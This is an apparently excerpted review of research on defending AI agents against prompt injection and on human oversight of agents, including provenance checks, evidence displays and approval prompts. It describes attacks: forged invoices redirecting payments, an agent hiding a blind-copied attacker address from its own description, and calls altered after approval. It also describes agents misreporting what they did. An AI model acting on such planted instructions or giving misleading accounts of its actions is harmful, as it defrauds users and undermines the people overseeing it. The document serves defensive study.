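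ProvenanceGuard also relies on the agent's own account of each step, so it can approve a call that fits a bad plan. The benchmark runs contained no such accounts, so She et al. had GPT-5 reconstruct them.

For Harrow Print, the second check would pass 2207 whichever document the agent had used, because it relies on a model's judgment that the evidence fits. It might also pass 5530, since the stranger's email is an earlier tool result that contains the number. The third check could stop the correct payment, because the context contains three account numbers and the model might decide that the user has to choose among them. Giving the checking model the company's rule would help with both problems. She and colleagues designed the system for honest misunderstandings and left planted instructions to other defences.

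### Choosing between two actions

PROVISO, by Yan and colleagues, divides the agent's inputs into two kinds. *Trusted observations* are the user's request, the deployment's policy and the tool descriptions. *External observations* are everything the agent reads while working. Trusted observations must authorize the operation and its target, while the details may come from either kind. In the paper's invoice example, the invoice may supply the amount but may not replace account B with account C.

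PROVISO then compares the proposed action with an alternative, such as paying B or refusing to pay, and chooses the one with the higher estimated value. The comparison takes into account that blocking a payment leaves an invoice unpaid.

PROVISO uses a network with 17.4 million trainable parameters instead of a hand-written authority rule. The network receives pieces of text tagged as trusted, external, proposed action or alternative. It learns from labelled examples which actions turned out to be safe and useful, and must be retrained for each setting.

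On ToolSafe, a benchmark of individual tool calls, PROVISO caught 339 of 340 unsafe calls and blocked 5 of 367 safe ones. Its F1 score was 99.12, compared with 92.05 for the best competitor. On SkillsBench, which tests whether a system can spot malicious add-on packages for agents, it scored 85.81 against 71.97. On AgentDojo, 0.28 percent of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 85.4 percent of its tasks while under attack.

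Yan and colleagues also built a payment task in which the user authorizes an invoice and the agent reads ledger links and payment notes. In a quarter of the cases, the files conflict with what the user authorized. PROVISO normally retrieves evidence twice, so that after detecting a mismatch, it can look up where the suspicious recipient came from. It scored 88.5 percent with both retrievals and 78.5 percent with only the first, and unsafe transfers stayed below 0.4 percent either way. The second retrieval helped most when the sources conflicted.

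It isn't clear how much the source tags contribute to these results. Removing them on SkillsBench lowered F1 only from 85.81 to 85.32, which could be due to chance. On AgentDojo, PROVISO chose between two complete recorded runs, one of them produced by an existing defence. The outside text was part of each run and had no tag of its own.

Two categories are also too few for Harrow Print. The supplier record and the stranger's email both reach the agent through tools, so both count as external. Given enough labelled payments, PROVISO might learn to treat them differently, but the approver would have no written rule to read.

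### Who writes the rules

In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) advocate rules that apply to each argument of a tool call. Their system, PACT, gives each tool a contract that assigns every argument a role, such as the target of an action or the content of a message. The contract sets how trusted a value must be to fill each role and can forbid values from particular origins. For example, a contract can let a web page supply the body of an email but not its recipient.

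In constructed scenarios where the software had the true origin of every value, PACT blocked all attacks at every level of detail. The share of legitimate actions it allowed rose with the level of detail, from 8.3 percent when it treated each call as a single unit, to 58.3 percent with one trust threshold for all of a tool's arguments, to 100 percent with a rule for each argument's role.

The results were weaker when software had to write the contracts and infer the origins. On 20 real tools, it assigned 87.1 percent of roles and 77.4 percent of origins correctly. On AgentDojo, PACT still stopped all attacks on the three strongest models tested, but those agents completed 38 to 46 percent of their tasks, compared with 46 to 60 percent without a defence. Software can't reliably tell an argument's role from its name alone. Fan and colleagues point out that an argument called "query" may be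 content in one tool and close to a command in another, so whoever builds the tool is best placed to declare what the argument does.

Correctly classifying an argument's role doesn't determine which source has the authority to fill it. PACT classifies an account number as a target, and a strict rule for targets could block account 2207 as well as 5530, because both numbers come from tools. Someone at the company has to specify that the supplier record may fill this argument and the other documents may not.

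*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) uses a language model to write such rules for each task. Its system, AuthGraph, shows a planning model only the user's request and the list of tools, so planted text can't affect the plan. The planner names the permitted source for each argument that matters for security. For example, if a flight code must come from the flight search, the software rejects a code that appears only in a hotel listing.

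On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AuthGraph cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 40 to 1 percent, while task completion without attacks fell only from 79 to 76 percent. Without the check on argument sources, 18 percent of attacks succeeded. For Harrow Print, though, the planner might reasonably name the invoice as the source of the account, because the company's rule is in neither the request nor the tool list, so the company would have to add the rule.

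With that rule in place, AuthGraph would find 2207 in the supplier lookup's result and allow the payment, even if the agent had copied the number from the invoice. This protects the October payment without anyone measuring influence, but it wouldn't reveal a habit of copying numbers from invoices, which could matter in November.

Responsibility for the rules would then be divided as follows:

| Choice | What may determine it | Who decides that |
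| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether to pay | User's request | User, within company policy |
| Payee | User's request | User |
| Amount | October invoice | User, by pointing to the invoice |
| Account | Supplier record | Company |

Authority can also change while the agent is working. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) proposes storing user authority, authoritative evidence and the conclusions drawn from them as separate items, each with a version number and a list of the versions it depends on. If the user switched from the October invoice to a corrected one, software could identify an amount still based on the old invoice.

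A user may also try to delegate a choice that isn't theirs to make, such as by telling the agent to pay whatever account the stranger's email gives. Wang, Li and Tian treat a request to act on an email as the user's decision to trust it, and leave any resulting harm outside AuthGraph's scope. A finance department would probably want its account rule to override the user's instruction, so the policy has to specify who prevails when the user and the company disagree.

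## What experiments show about displaying sources and evidence with AI answers

An approver who sees the supplier record next to account 2207 should find it easier to notice a wrong number. Several experiments have tested whether people catch more errors when software shows them evidence. In most of them, participants decide whether to accept an AI's answer to a question or its verdict on a claim. They aren't approving an action, so no money is transferred if they decide badly.

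The results need to be separated by whether the AI was right or wrong, because showing sources and evidence can raise people's average accuracy while making them worse at catching the AI's errors.

### Evidence with and without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed comparison. Online workers rated whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. A separate AI assistant had searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and given an overall judgment with a confidence score. The study had ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without the assistant, and each of the others saw a different part or arrangement of its output.

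The main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. The assistant was right about 60.5 percent of them, worse than people did on their own.

| What the raters saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing from the assistant | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and judgment | 86% | below 61.5% |

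Of the nine assisted versions, only the one that showed the evidence alone significantly raised accuracy overall. It helped when the assistant was right. The small improvement when the assistant was wrong could be due to chance, so it is best read as no sign of harm. Adding the reasoning and the judgment raised accuracy even more when the assistant was right, but significantly reduced it when the assistant was wrong.

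A wrong judgment shown with only a confidence score also significantly lowered people's accuracy. A wrong judgment shown alone lowered accuracy by an amount that could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that showing only a judgment misleads people. In another version, the assistant argued for both possible ratings, which neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because people ignored it.

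In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to checking a payment. They asked 162 people to check details, such as a study's location or main finding, that an AI had extracted from three news articles about conservation research. About 30 percent of the details were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

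| Supporting information | Time per correct decision | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Errors caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full article | 45.8 s | 71.5% | 91% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 s | 64.7% | 84% | 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 s | 86.5% | 98% | 40% |

The last two columns are estimates, calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates by assuming that exactly 30 percent of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 85.7, 83.1 and 80.8 percent, and those differences could be due to chance. Overall accuracy alone would not show that people with the explanation missed more than half of the errors.

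The explanation may have been unusually misleading because participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had prompted the model to justify the answer. The model sometimes objected to the answer anyway. A model asked to look for errors might have misled participants less.

Both experiments suggest that people judge better from the original text than from text accompanied by an AI's conclusion. When the AI was right, quotations helped Jain and colleagues' raters accept its answers, but Irons and colleagues' participants accepted fewer correct answers with three paragraphs than with the full article. The results differ partly because Jain and colleagues' comparison group had no assistance, while Irons and colleagues' had the complete source. Three paragraphs can also leave out the sentence that settles the matter, and Irons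 and colleagues speculate that people then prefer to reject the answer. An approver who sees the supplier record but not the invoice total might reject a correct payment for the same reason.

The explanation lowered accuracy on lists and summaries, but for short answers, such as a location, accuracy was about the same in all three groups. An account number is a short answer, so a persuasive explanation may be less dangerous when the approver is checking that number than when they are making the broader decision about whether the company owes the money.

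Practice also changed the results. In a later round, the accuracy of Jain and colleagues' raters without AI help rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent on the full set of 1,918 sentences. Showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the full output with judgment and confidence now lowered accuracy overall. Someone who approves supplier payments every day is probably more like these practised raters than the beginners.

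### Whether people open the sources

Evidence on the screen differs from a link that someone has to open. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults eight yes-or-no style factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI that was right half the time. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered these questions correctly. Each AI answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

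| What came with the answer | Participants' accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Links helped in both cases, while an explanation made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. With links alone, people still accepted 68.2 percent of the wrong answers.

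Depending on the condition, people opened a link only 22 to 28 percent of the time, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 37.0 percent if the person had opened a link, 24.2 percent if links were shown but not opened, and 19.5 percent with no links. Overall, links raised accuracy in these cases by about 8 percentage points. Weighted by group size, a little over 4 of those points come from cases where someone opened a link, and the rest from cases where nobody did.

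That division is rough because people chose whether to click. Those who did may have been more careful, or may already have doubted the answer. Unopened links might have helped by making people think longer, as Kim and colleagues suggest. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, people spent an average of 1.39 minutes on a question with links and 0.89 minutes without, but the first figure includes time spent reading the linked pages. The benefit of opening a link is easier to explain, because the pages were real and mostly accurate and so tended to contradict a wrong answer. 45 participants wrote that they had overruled the AI because of such a conflict.

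People opened far more evidence in the experiment reported in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026). The 208 participants each saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict, the AI's certainty and two documents that opened in the same window. They had up to five minutes per claim to choose between using the verdict and doing more research. Sixty-four percent opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none.

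Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4 percent of the time when it was right and 35.7 percent when it was wrong. The documents were available to everyone, so the experiment can't show how much they contributed. It varied the explanation instead:

| Explanation | Used a right verdict | Used a wrong verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, only the verdict and certainty | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
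| Reasons for the AI's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between the rows could be due to chance, but the explanations clearly reduced how much people read. People without an explanation opened all the documents 83 percent of the time, compared with 57 and 55 percent in the two groups that had one. People seem to have used the explanation in place of some of the evidence, though overreliance did not measurably increase. Both kinds of explanation referred to specific passages, so readers could check them against the documents, and some reported finding errors in the AI's logic that way.

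Choosing more research is also easier than identifying an error, and someone who declined a wrong verdict may simply have been unsure. The same experiment appears as a chapter of Sun (2026), *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis by one of the researchers, so the thesis doesn't count as a second confirmation.

Putting the documents in the same window probably encouraged people to read them, but convenience can't fully explain why they did. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask a chatbot anything they liked. Participants could check a citation by hovering over its number, but they did so for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or 9.8 percent. Hovering showed only a web address, so they had less to gain than from opening a document. They were also asking their own questions,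 whereas Warren and colleagues told participants that their job was to assess an AI's verdicts. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, where people thought aloud during the task, the rate of opening sources was 63.8 percent. Approvers should be more likely to check sources because checking is their stated job.

Clicks alone are weak evidence of whether people used what they found. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), 372 people wrote essays with a chat assistant that displayed citations in one of four ways. The version that hid the citations' content behind badges naturally got more clicks, but people typed about as many citations into their essays with all four versions.

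### Evidence that appears to support a wrong answer

Reading the source doesn't always protect people from false reliance on a model. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone and then with the chance to change their answer. Before deciding, they saw a model's answer with the passages it had cited and judged whether each passage supported it. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

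The decisions that matter most here are those where either the physician or the model was right at first, but not both:

| Situation | At least one passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician wrong, model right: switched to the model's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

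In one study, physicians who thought a passage supported a wrong answer usually gave up their own correct one. They had to rate every passage, so unopened sources can't explain the change. Some passages were about the right disease or drug but didn't establish the answer, and the physicians didn't reliably distinguish these from passages that did.

The second row rests on only 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't randomly assign good and bad citations. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing the model's answer. If the answer had already persuaded them, they might have rated its citations more generously, so the rating would partly result from the change of mind. The study also had no citation-free version for comparison, so it can't show that the citations themselves caused the harm.

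The links in Kim and colleagues' study led to mostly accurate pages, chosen without regard to whether they agreed with the AI's answer, so opening one often exposed an error in that answer. The physicians saw passages that the model had selected, and a passage that led the model to a wrong answer could easily mislead them too. This difference may explain why evidence reduced overreliance in Kim and colleagues' study but accompanied it in the study of physicians.

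Payments have the same problem. If a forged invoice leads an agent to propose paying account 5530, an approver who opens the invoice will find that number there, and the payment will seem supported. The supplier record would expose the error, so it seems safer for the software to fetch the authoritative record for each argument, whether or not the agent cited it.

Bad citations can also reassure people who never open them. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested AI search results on a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Reference links increased trust about as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. Ding and colleagues found that even random citations increased trust, though relevant ones increased it more. Citations from current research tools tend to look sound. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), most links worked and led to relevant pages,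 but only 24 to 77 percent of the claims passed a fact check, depending on the model.

### When trust falls but behaviour doesn't change

The preceding trust experiments asked people how they felt about an answer, which may not predict what they do with it. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) measured both feelings and behavior. Their interface breaks an AI's answer into claims and links each one to evidence in the source papers. It marks both unsupported claims and relevant findings that the answer left out. The comparison interface let users click through to the source text, so the study tested more detailed links against ordinary citations.

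Twenty-six NASA researchers used both interfaces. In one task they edited an AI-written comparison of four papers on Mars exploration, and in the other they edited an AI-written defence of one of those papers. Each draft was about 300 words long.

| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance on the draft (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
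| Confidence in their own edits and final text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

The researchers' trust in the model fell significantly, as did usability, but they kept about as much of its text. The changes in reliance and confidence could be due to chance.

The study measured reliance as the share of the draft's wording that survived, calculated as 1 minus the number of word edits divided by the length of the longer text. This measure is crude because someone could correct a serious error by changing one number, and leaving a good sentence alone isn't overreliance. The study didn't separate right passages from wrong ones, so it can't show whether people caught more errors. With 26 people, it could also have missed a modest effect.

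Time pressure is a plausible reason for the gap. The researchers had about 20 minutes per task, the papers were 11 to 16 pages long, and the system was slow. More than half mentioned the time limit, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Warren and colleagues also set a limit, but five minutes was enough to open two documents about a single claim. The amount of reading per minute may matter more than whether there is a deadline, but this is a guess because neither team varied the time allowed.

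The effort needed to act on a doubt probably also matters. A suspicious editor has to find the right information and rewrite a paragraph, but a suspicious approver only has to press "reject". Lower trust might therefore change approvers' behaviour more than it changed the editors', and lead them to reject some correct payments.

When Kim and colleagues added source links to wrong AI answers that had no explanations, people followed those answers less often. But their average confidence in their own final answers rose from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, even though most of those final answers were still wrong.

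People who trust an AI more also tend to rely on it more. Irons and colleagues found a correlation of 0.57 between trust in the AI and accepting its answers, and Warren and colleagues found one of 0.43. In the PaperTrail study, trust and reliance had a rank correlation of 0.57 with ordinary citations but only 0.06 with the new interface. A display that lowers trust therefore doesn't necessarily lower reliance.

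### From answers to payments

The findings about layout seem most likely to apply to payments. The approver should see the relevant line of the supplier record beside the account number, in the same window, without an AI's opinion of whether the payment is correct. Having ordinary software check whether the two account numbers match exactly is less risky than showing an AI's verdict, because the software will rarely be wrong about that. But a green tick beside the account number could lead an approver to assume that someone had checked the whole payment, a risk these experiments didn't test.

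The AI was wrong in half of the cases in two of the experiments, in about 30 percent in another, and in about 40 percent of the difficult sentences in Jain and colleagues' work. Errors in real payments should be much rarer, which changes the balance between missed errors and false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed payments are wrong and approvers behave as in Irons and colleagues' experiment. The group shown three paragraphs would stop about 8 wrong payments and 160 right ones, while the group shown the explanation would stop about 4 wrong payments and 20 right ones. The better display would then depend on how the loss from a wrong payment compares with the cost of investigating a false alarm. People would probably also become less watchful if nearly everything they checked was correct.

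These experiments also don't test whether people consider a source's authority. In all of them, the question was whether an answer was true, which doesn't depend on whether its source was authorized to provide it. They therefore can't show whether people would notice that an agent took the correct account number from a document that wasn't allowed to supply it.

The largest gap is that these displays mostly show support, not measured influence. In several of the experiments, the evidence couldn't have influenced the answer at all, or the researchers had no reason to check whether it did:

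| Study | How the evidence came to be beside the answer | Evidence of influence on the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and colleagues | The researchers added links from Perplexity to answers written by ChatGPT | None, since the links came from another system |
| Ding and colleagues | A web search used the finished answer as its query | None, since the search came afterwards |
| Irons and colleagues | Software picked the paragraphs most similar to the answer | Not tested |
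| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | Software matched claims in the answer to claims in the papers | Not tested |
| Chanda and colleagues | The model listed the passages it had used | The model's own statement |
| Warren and colleagues | The model received both documents as input | A recorded input, but no test of its effect on the verdict |

Whether the AI used the page it cites hardly matters for catching wrong answers, because a page that contradicts the AI is useful even if the AI never read it. It does matter when someone wants to know how the AI reached its answer, and people readily assume that a citation shows this. In the think-aloud study by Kim and colleagues, one participant took a citation to mean "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source". Several others also read explanations as accounts of how the system had reached its answer, while three participants who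 knew a lot about language models firmly disagreed.

BLIP, the excerpt-finding tool by Lin and colleagues, was one of two displays that came closer to showing which inputs influenced the answer, because it reruns the model. Eight people rated its excerpts 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness in supporting the answer, though one of them complained that "provenance should explain why this answer". These ratings don't measure whether the excerpts helped people catch more errors.

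The other is the explanation of certainty in Warren and colleagues' experiment. Software identified which agreements and conflicts between the claim and the documents affected the model's certainty, and a model then described them in words. Participants who saw this explanation relied on wrong verdicts about as often as those who saw ordinary reasons, and some found it confusing. This was only a partial test of showing influence, because the researchers had edited some of the explanations by hand and the explanations covered what affected the model's certainty rather than its verdict.

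Sun judges explanations by their faithfulness, plausibility, and usefulness for the reader's task. The experiments on displays measure plausibility and usefulness, and a screen that put the supplier record beside 2207 could do well on both without being faithful. Labelling the link "matches the supplier record" instead of "taken from the supplier record" would at least be accurate, but no one has tested whether approvers would notice the difference.

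## Whether people catch agents' errors when they review runs and approve actions

An agent's work is harder to check than a single answer. Someone reviewing a finished run has to find one wrong step among many, and someone approving a payment has to decide before the agent sends the money. In studies of both tasks, usually with agents that browse the web, write code or manage a person's day, people missed many errors.

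### Reviewing a finished run

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and reviewed its work in the ordinary display, which lists every action with explanations, screenshots and summaries. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to add a pizza to an online cart, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out the saving from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to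 the cart, and the participant read this and believed it, but the cart held only two.

The second study replaced the long list with three kinds of summary:

- a flowchart of the agent's main actions;
- a short text with citations that opened the relevant screenshots;
- a checklist of requirements the answer had to meet, with a list of assumptions the agent had made.

Participants used each summary to judge three finished tasks, two of which had wrong answers.

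| Summary | Wrong answers detected | Right answers accepted | Average time per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Participants used each summary on different tasks, so some of the difference may come from how hard the errors were to find. The checklist also took the longest, and participants using it went back to the full log more often.

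People who accepted a wrong answer most often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart encourages this judgment because it shows the plan, which was usually fine. The errors were in how the agent carried out a step, such as reading the wrong price or skipping a condition, and a box labelled "find the price" looks the same whether or not the agent read the right one. For the Harrow Print payment, the flowchart would show "open invoice, look up supplier, propose payment" even if the agent had ignored the supplier record and taken the account number from somewhere else.

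Removing the process wasn't a good solution either. Some participants found the checklist disconnected from what the agent had done and couldn't fit its items together. They also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and not found, and which sources it had never tried. An approver needs to know this too. The most important fact about a payment may be that the agent never opened the supplier record, which a list of the sources it did open won't make obvious.

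The third study combined the checklist with the full log, so that clicking a requirement jumped to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each used both this design and the ordinary display. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Ordinary display | New design | Hedges' *g* |
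| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and accepted 22 of 24 right answers with the ordinary display and all 24 with the new one. The small gain in accuracy therefore came entirely from right answers. The gain in speed could be due to chance, and the 95 percent interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero.

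The extra confidence may have come from the green check marks beside requirements. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's own log, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a check mark. A payment screen would have the same fault if it showed "account verified" beside 2207 based on the agent's report.

### Feeling careful and catching the error

Coding studies can show more precisely where checking fails, because researchers can plant a known defect and watch how people respond. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent while wearing eye-tracking glasses. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the provided tests fail in another two, and had a silent defect that the tests missed in the remaining two. The instructions explained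 that the tests covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39 percent). The study compares this measure of *effective* oversight with how careful people felt (*perceived* oversight) and what they visibly did (*behavioural* oversight).

Participants' confidence was nearly useless as a guide to whether they had fixed the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught it.

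Most participants also looked busy. The table follows the 71 tasks from the first extra check to the repair:

| What the participant did | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

The other two repairs came from less targeted checking. The largest loss is between the first two rows, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example wouldn't expose this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

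Someone approving a payment can make the same mistake. If account 5530 came from a forged invoice, comparing it with that invoice will always show a match, but the person has made a visible effort and will probably feel they have checked the account.

Eye movements didn't reliably separate the defects people caught from those they missed. Across all participants, people moved their eyes less often in tasks where they caught the defect. Among the 16 who caught one and missed one, that difference disappeared, and their gaze settled on a point more often when they caught the defect. Heart and breathing measures didn't help. Time on the task did help, averaging 10.8 minutes when people dealt with the defect and 5.8 when they missed it, though finding a defect also creates more work. So a company that logged whether approvers looked at a provenance panel would learn little about whether they had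 evaluated the payment.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When a task with a silent defect came immediately after one with failing tests, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, because the second figure comes from only six people and the defects varied greatly in difficulty. If the effect is real, it will rarely help people who approve a reliable agent's actions, because they will see very few failures.

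### Approving each action or setting rules in advance

People who review a run afterwards have time to investigate, but an approval prompt interrupts someone who wants the agent to get on with the job. Letting people decide in advance which kinds of action to allow can reduce these interruptions.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a preregistered experiment with 113 US residents who didn't work in software. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a day with 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions.

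One group approved or denied every action. A second group saw only the actions that an AI reviewer hadn't allowed automatically. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. All the prompts described the action in plain language and included the recipient, data or amount involved.

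| | Approved every action | AI reviewer | Own rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules got the least protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95 percent interval, 8.1 to 32.1 points). Their 14.5-point gap with the AI reviewer group was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added later recruits only to the rules group, so the assignment wasn't fully random.

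The rules themselves did little harm, since a person had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the day. The approval rate in the table makes the group look somewhat more permissive than it was, because it leaves out actions that "never" rules blocked without a prompt. The blocking rate includes those actions and was still the lowest. Writing a rule may have made participants feel that the prompts were already protecting them, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

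The middle group's result matters more for provenance displays. The AI reviewer flagged all seven overreach actions and only three others, so by the study's standard people should have denied seven of every ten prompts. But flagging the right actions was not enough to make people reject them, since they approved 46 percent of the overreach actions they saw.

Some of those approvals were probably sensible. Between 84 and 100 percent of people in each group let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked for but many would welcome. Excluding that action, people approved 32 percent of the overreach prompts when they decided on everything, 40 percent with the AI reviewer and 61 percent with their own rules. The participants seem to have judged actions by their usefulness rather than by the study's criterion, which was whether the user's request covered them. Similarly,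 an approver could accept the account number for the Harrow Print payment because it looks right, without asking whether its source had authority over it.

### Showing the action that will really run

In Yan's experiment, the description of each action was accurate. A real approval prompt can contain a description written by the agent, which a planted instruction may have corrupted. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested prompts that software outside the agent builds from the pending tool call. The software also stores the call and executes the stored version after approval, so the agent can't swap in a different one.

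No people took part. The approvers were 15 language models and several simulated humans whose chances of missing a detail the researchers had assumed.

In one case, the user asks the agent to email a report to their boss. The agent also blind-copies an attacker's address and leaves that out of its description. All 15 models approved the email when they read the agent's description, and all refused it when they saw an approval prompt built from the actual tool call. Across 23 attacks, showing the models the actual call raised the share they refused from 30 to 98 percent.

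They also refused 16 percent of harmless requests, up from none. Most of these refusals cited placeholder text such as "report placeholder", which the researchers had used in place of real message bodies. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2 percent. But a more detailed prompt gives the approver more to object to, and a list of sources could too.

The models did worst, at 88 percent, when the attacker had replaced a value with another plausible one. Account 5530 is such a replacement, and it looks no more suspicious than 2207 to someone who doesn't know Harrow Print's number.

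The agent's own explanation could also undo the benefit. When a simulated approver always believed the explanation, attacks succeeded 54 percent of the time even with the real call shown beside it. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5 percent, but it hardly changed the language models' decisions. Human approvers might resemble either, and the study can't show which.

Kodathala and colleagues also examined ten software frameworks for running agents. They could measure whether a call could change between approval and execution in eight of them, and in four it could. With those four, a different payment might go out from the one approved, even if the approver was careful and had a perfect provenance display.

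### Approval prompts in everyday use

People who use coding agents all day see far more approval prompts than laboratory participants, who see a few dozen at most. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as *approval fatigue*, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

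*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of these prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. An article about the change on the website Hyrax describes a test that provides better evidence because it used dangerous commands. Human testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6 percent, while the automated reviewer caught 937. The testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

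Anthropic has made automated review the default on most of its subscription plans. To compare it fully with human approvers, we would also need to know what share of safe commands the automated reviewer and the humans each blocked. The people in Yan's experiment did much better than these testers, perhaps because they saw only 18 plainly worded actions, more than a third of which were overreach.

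Hyrax also reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposes. People may read a plan more carefully because it covers a whole piece of work, or may reject it more readily because they have other ideas about how to proceed. If the first explanation is right, a single prompt for a complete payment might get more attention than separate prompts for opening the invoice, looking up the supplier and paying.

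Software practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues described similar habits. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7 percent said they read them carefully, 33.6 percent skimmed them and 20.6 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. When an agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges, 76.6 percent said they checked more closely, and 63.6 percent did so when the request was unexpected. These answers are self-reported, and the coding experiment suggests that people can overstate how carefully they review.

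Payments always look serious, so approvers will probably give them this selective attention at first, but that attention may fade in someone who approves forty invoices a day. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may reflect tiredness or a deadline. Software that learned from these approvals could end up making any payment the agent proposed.

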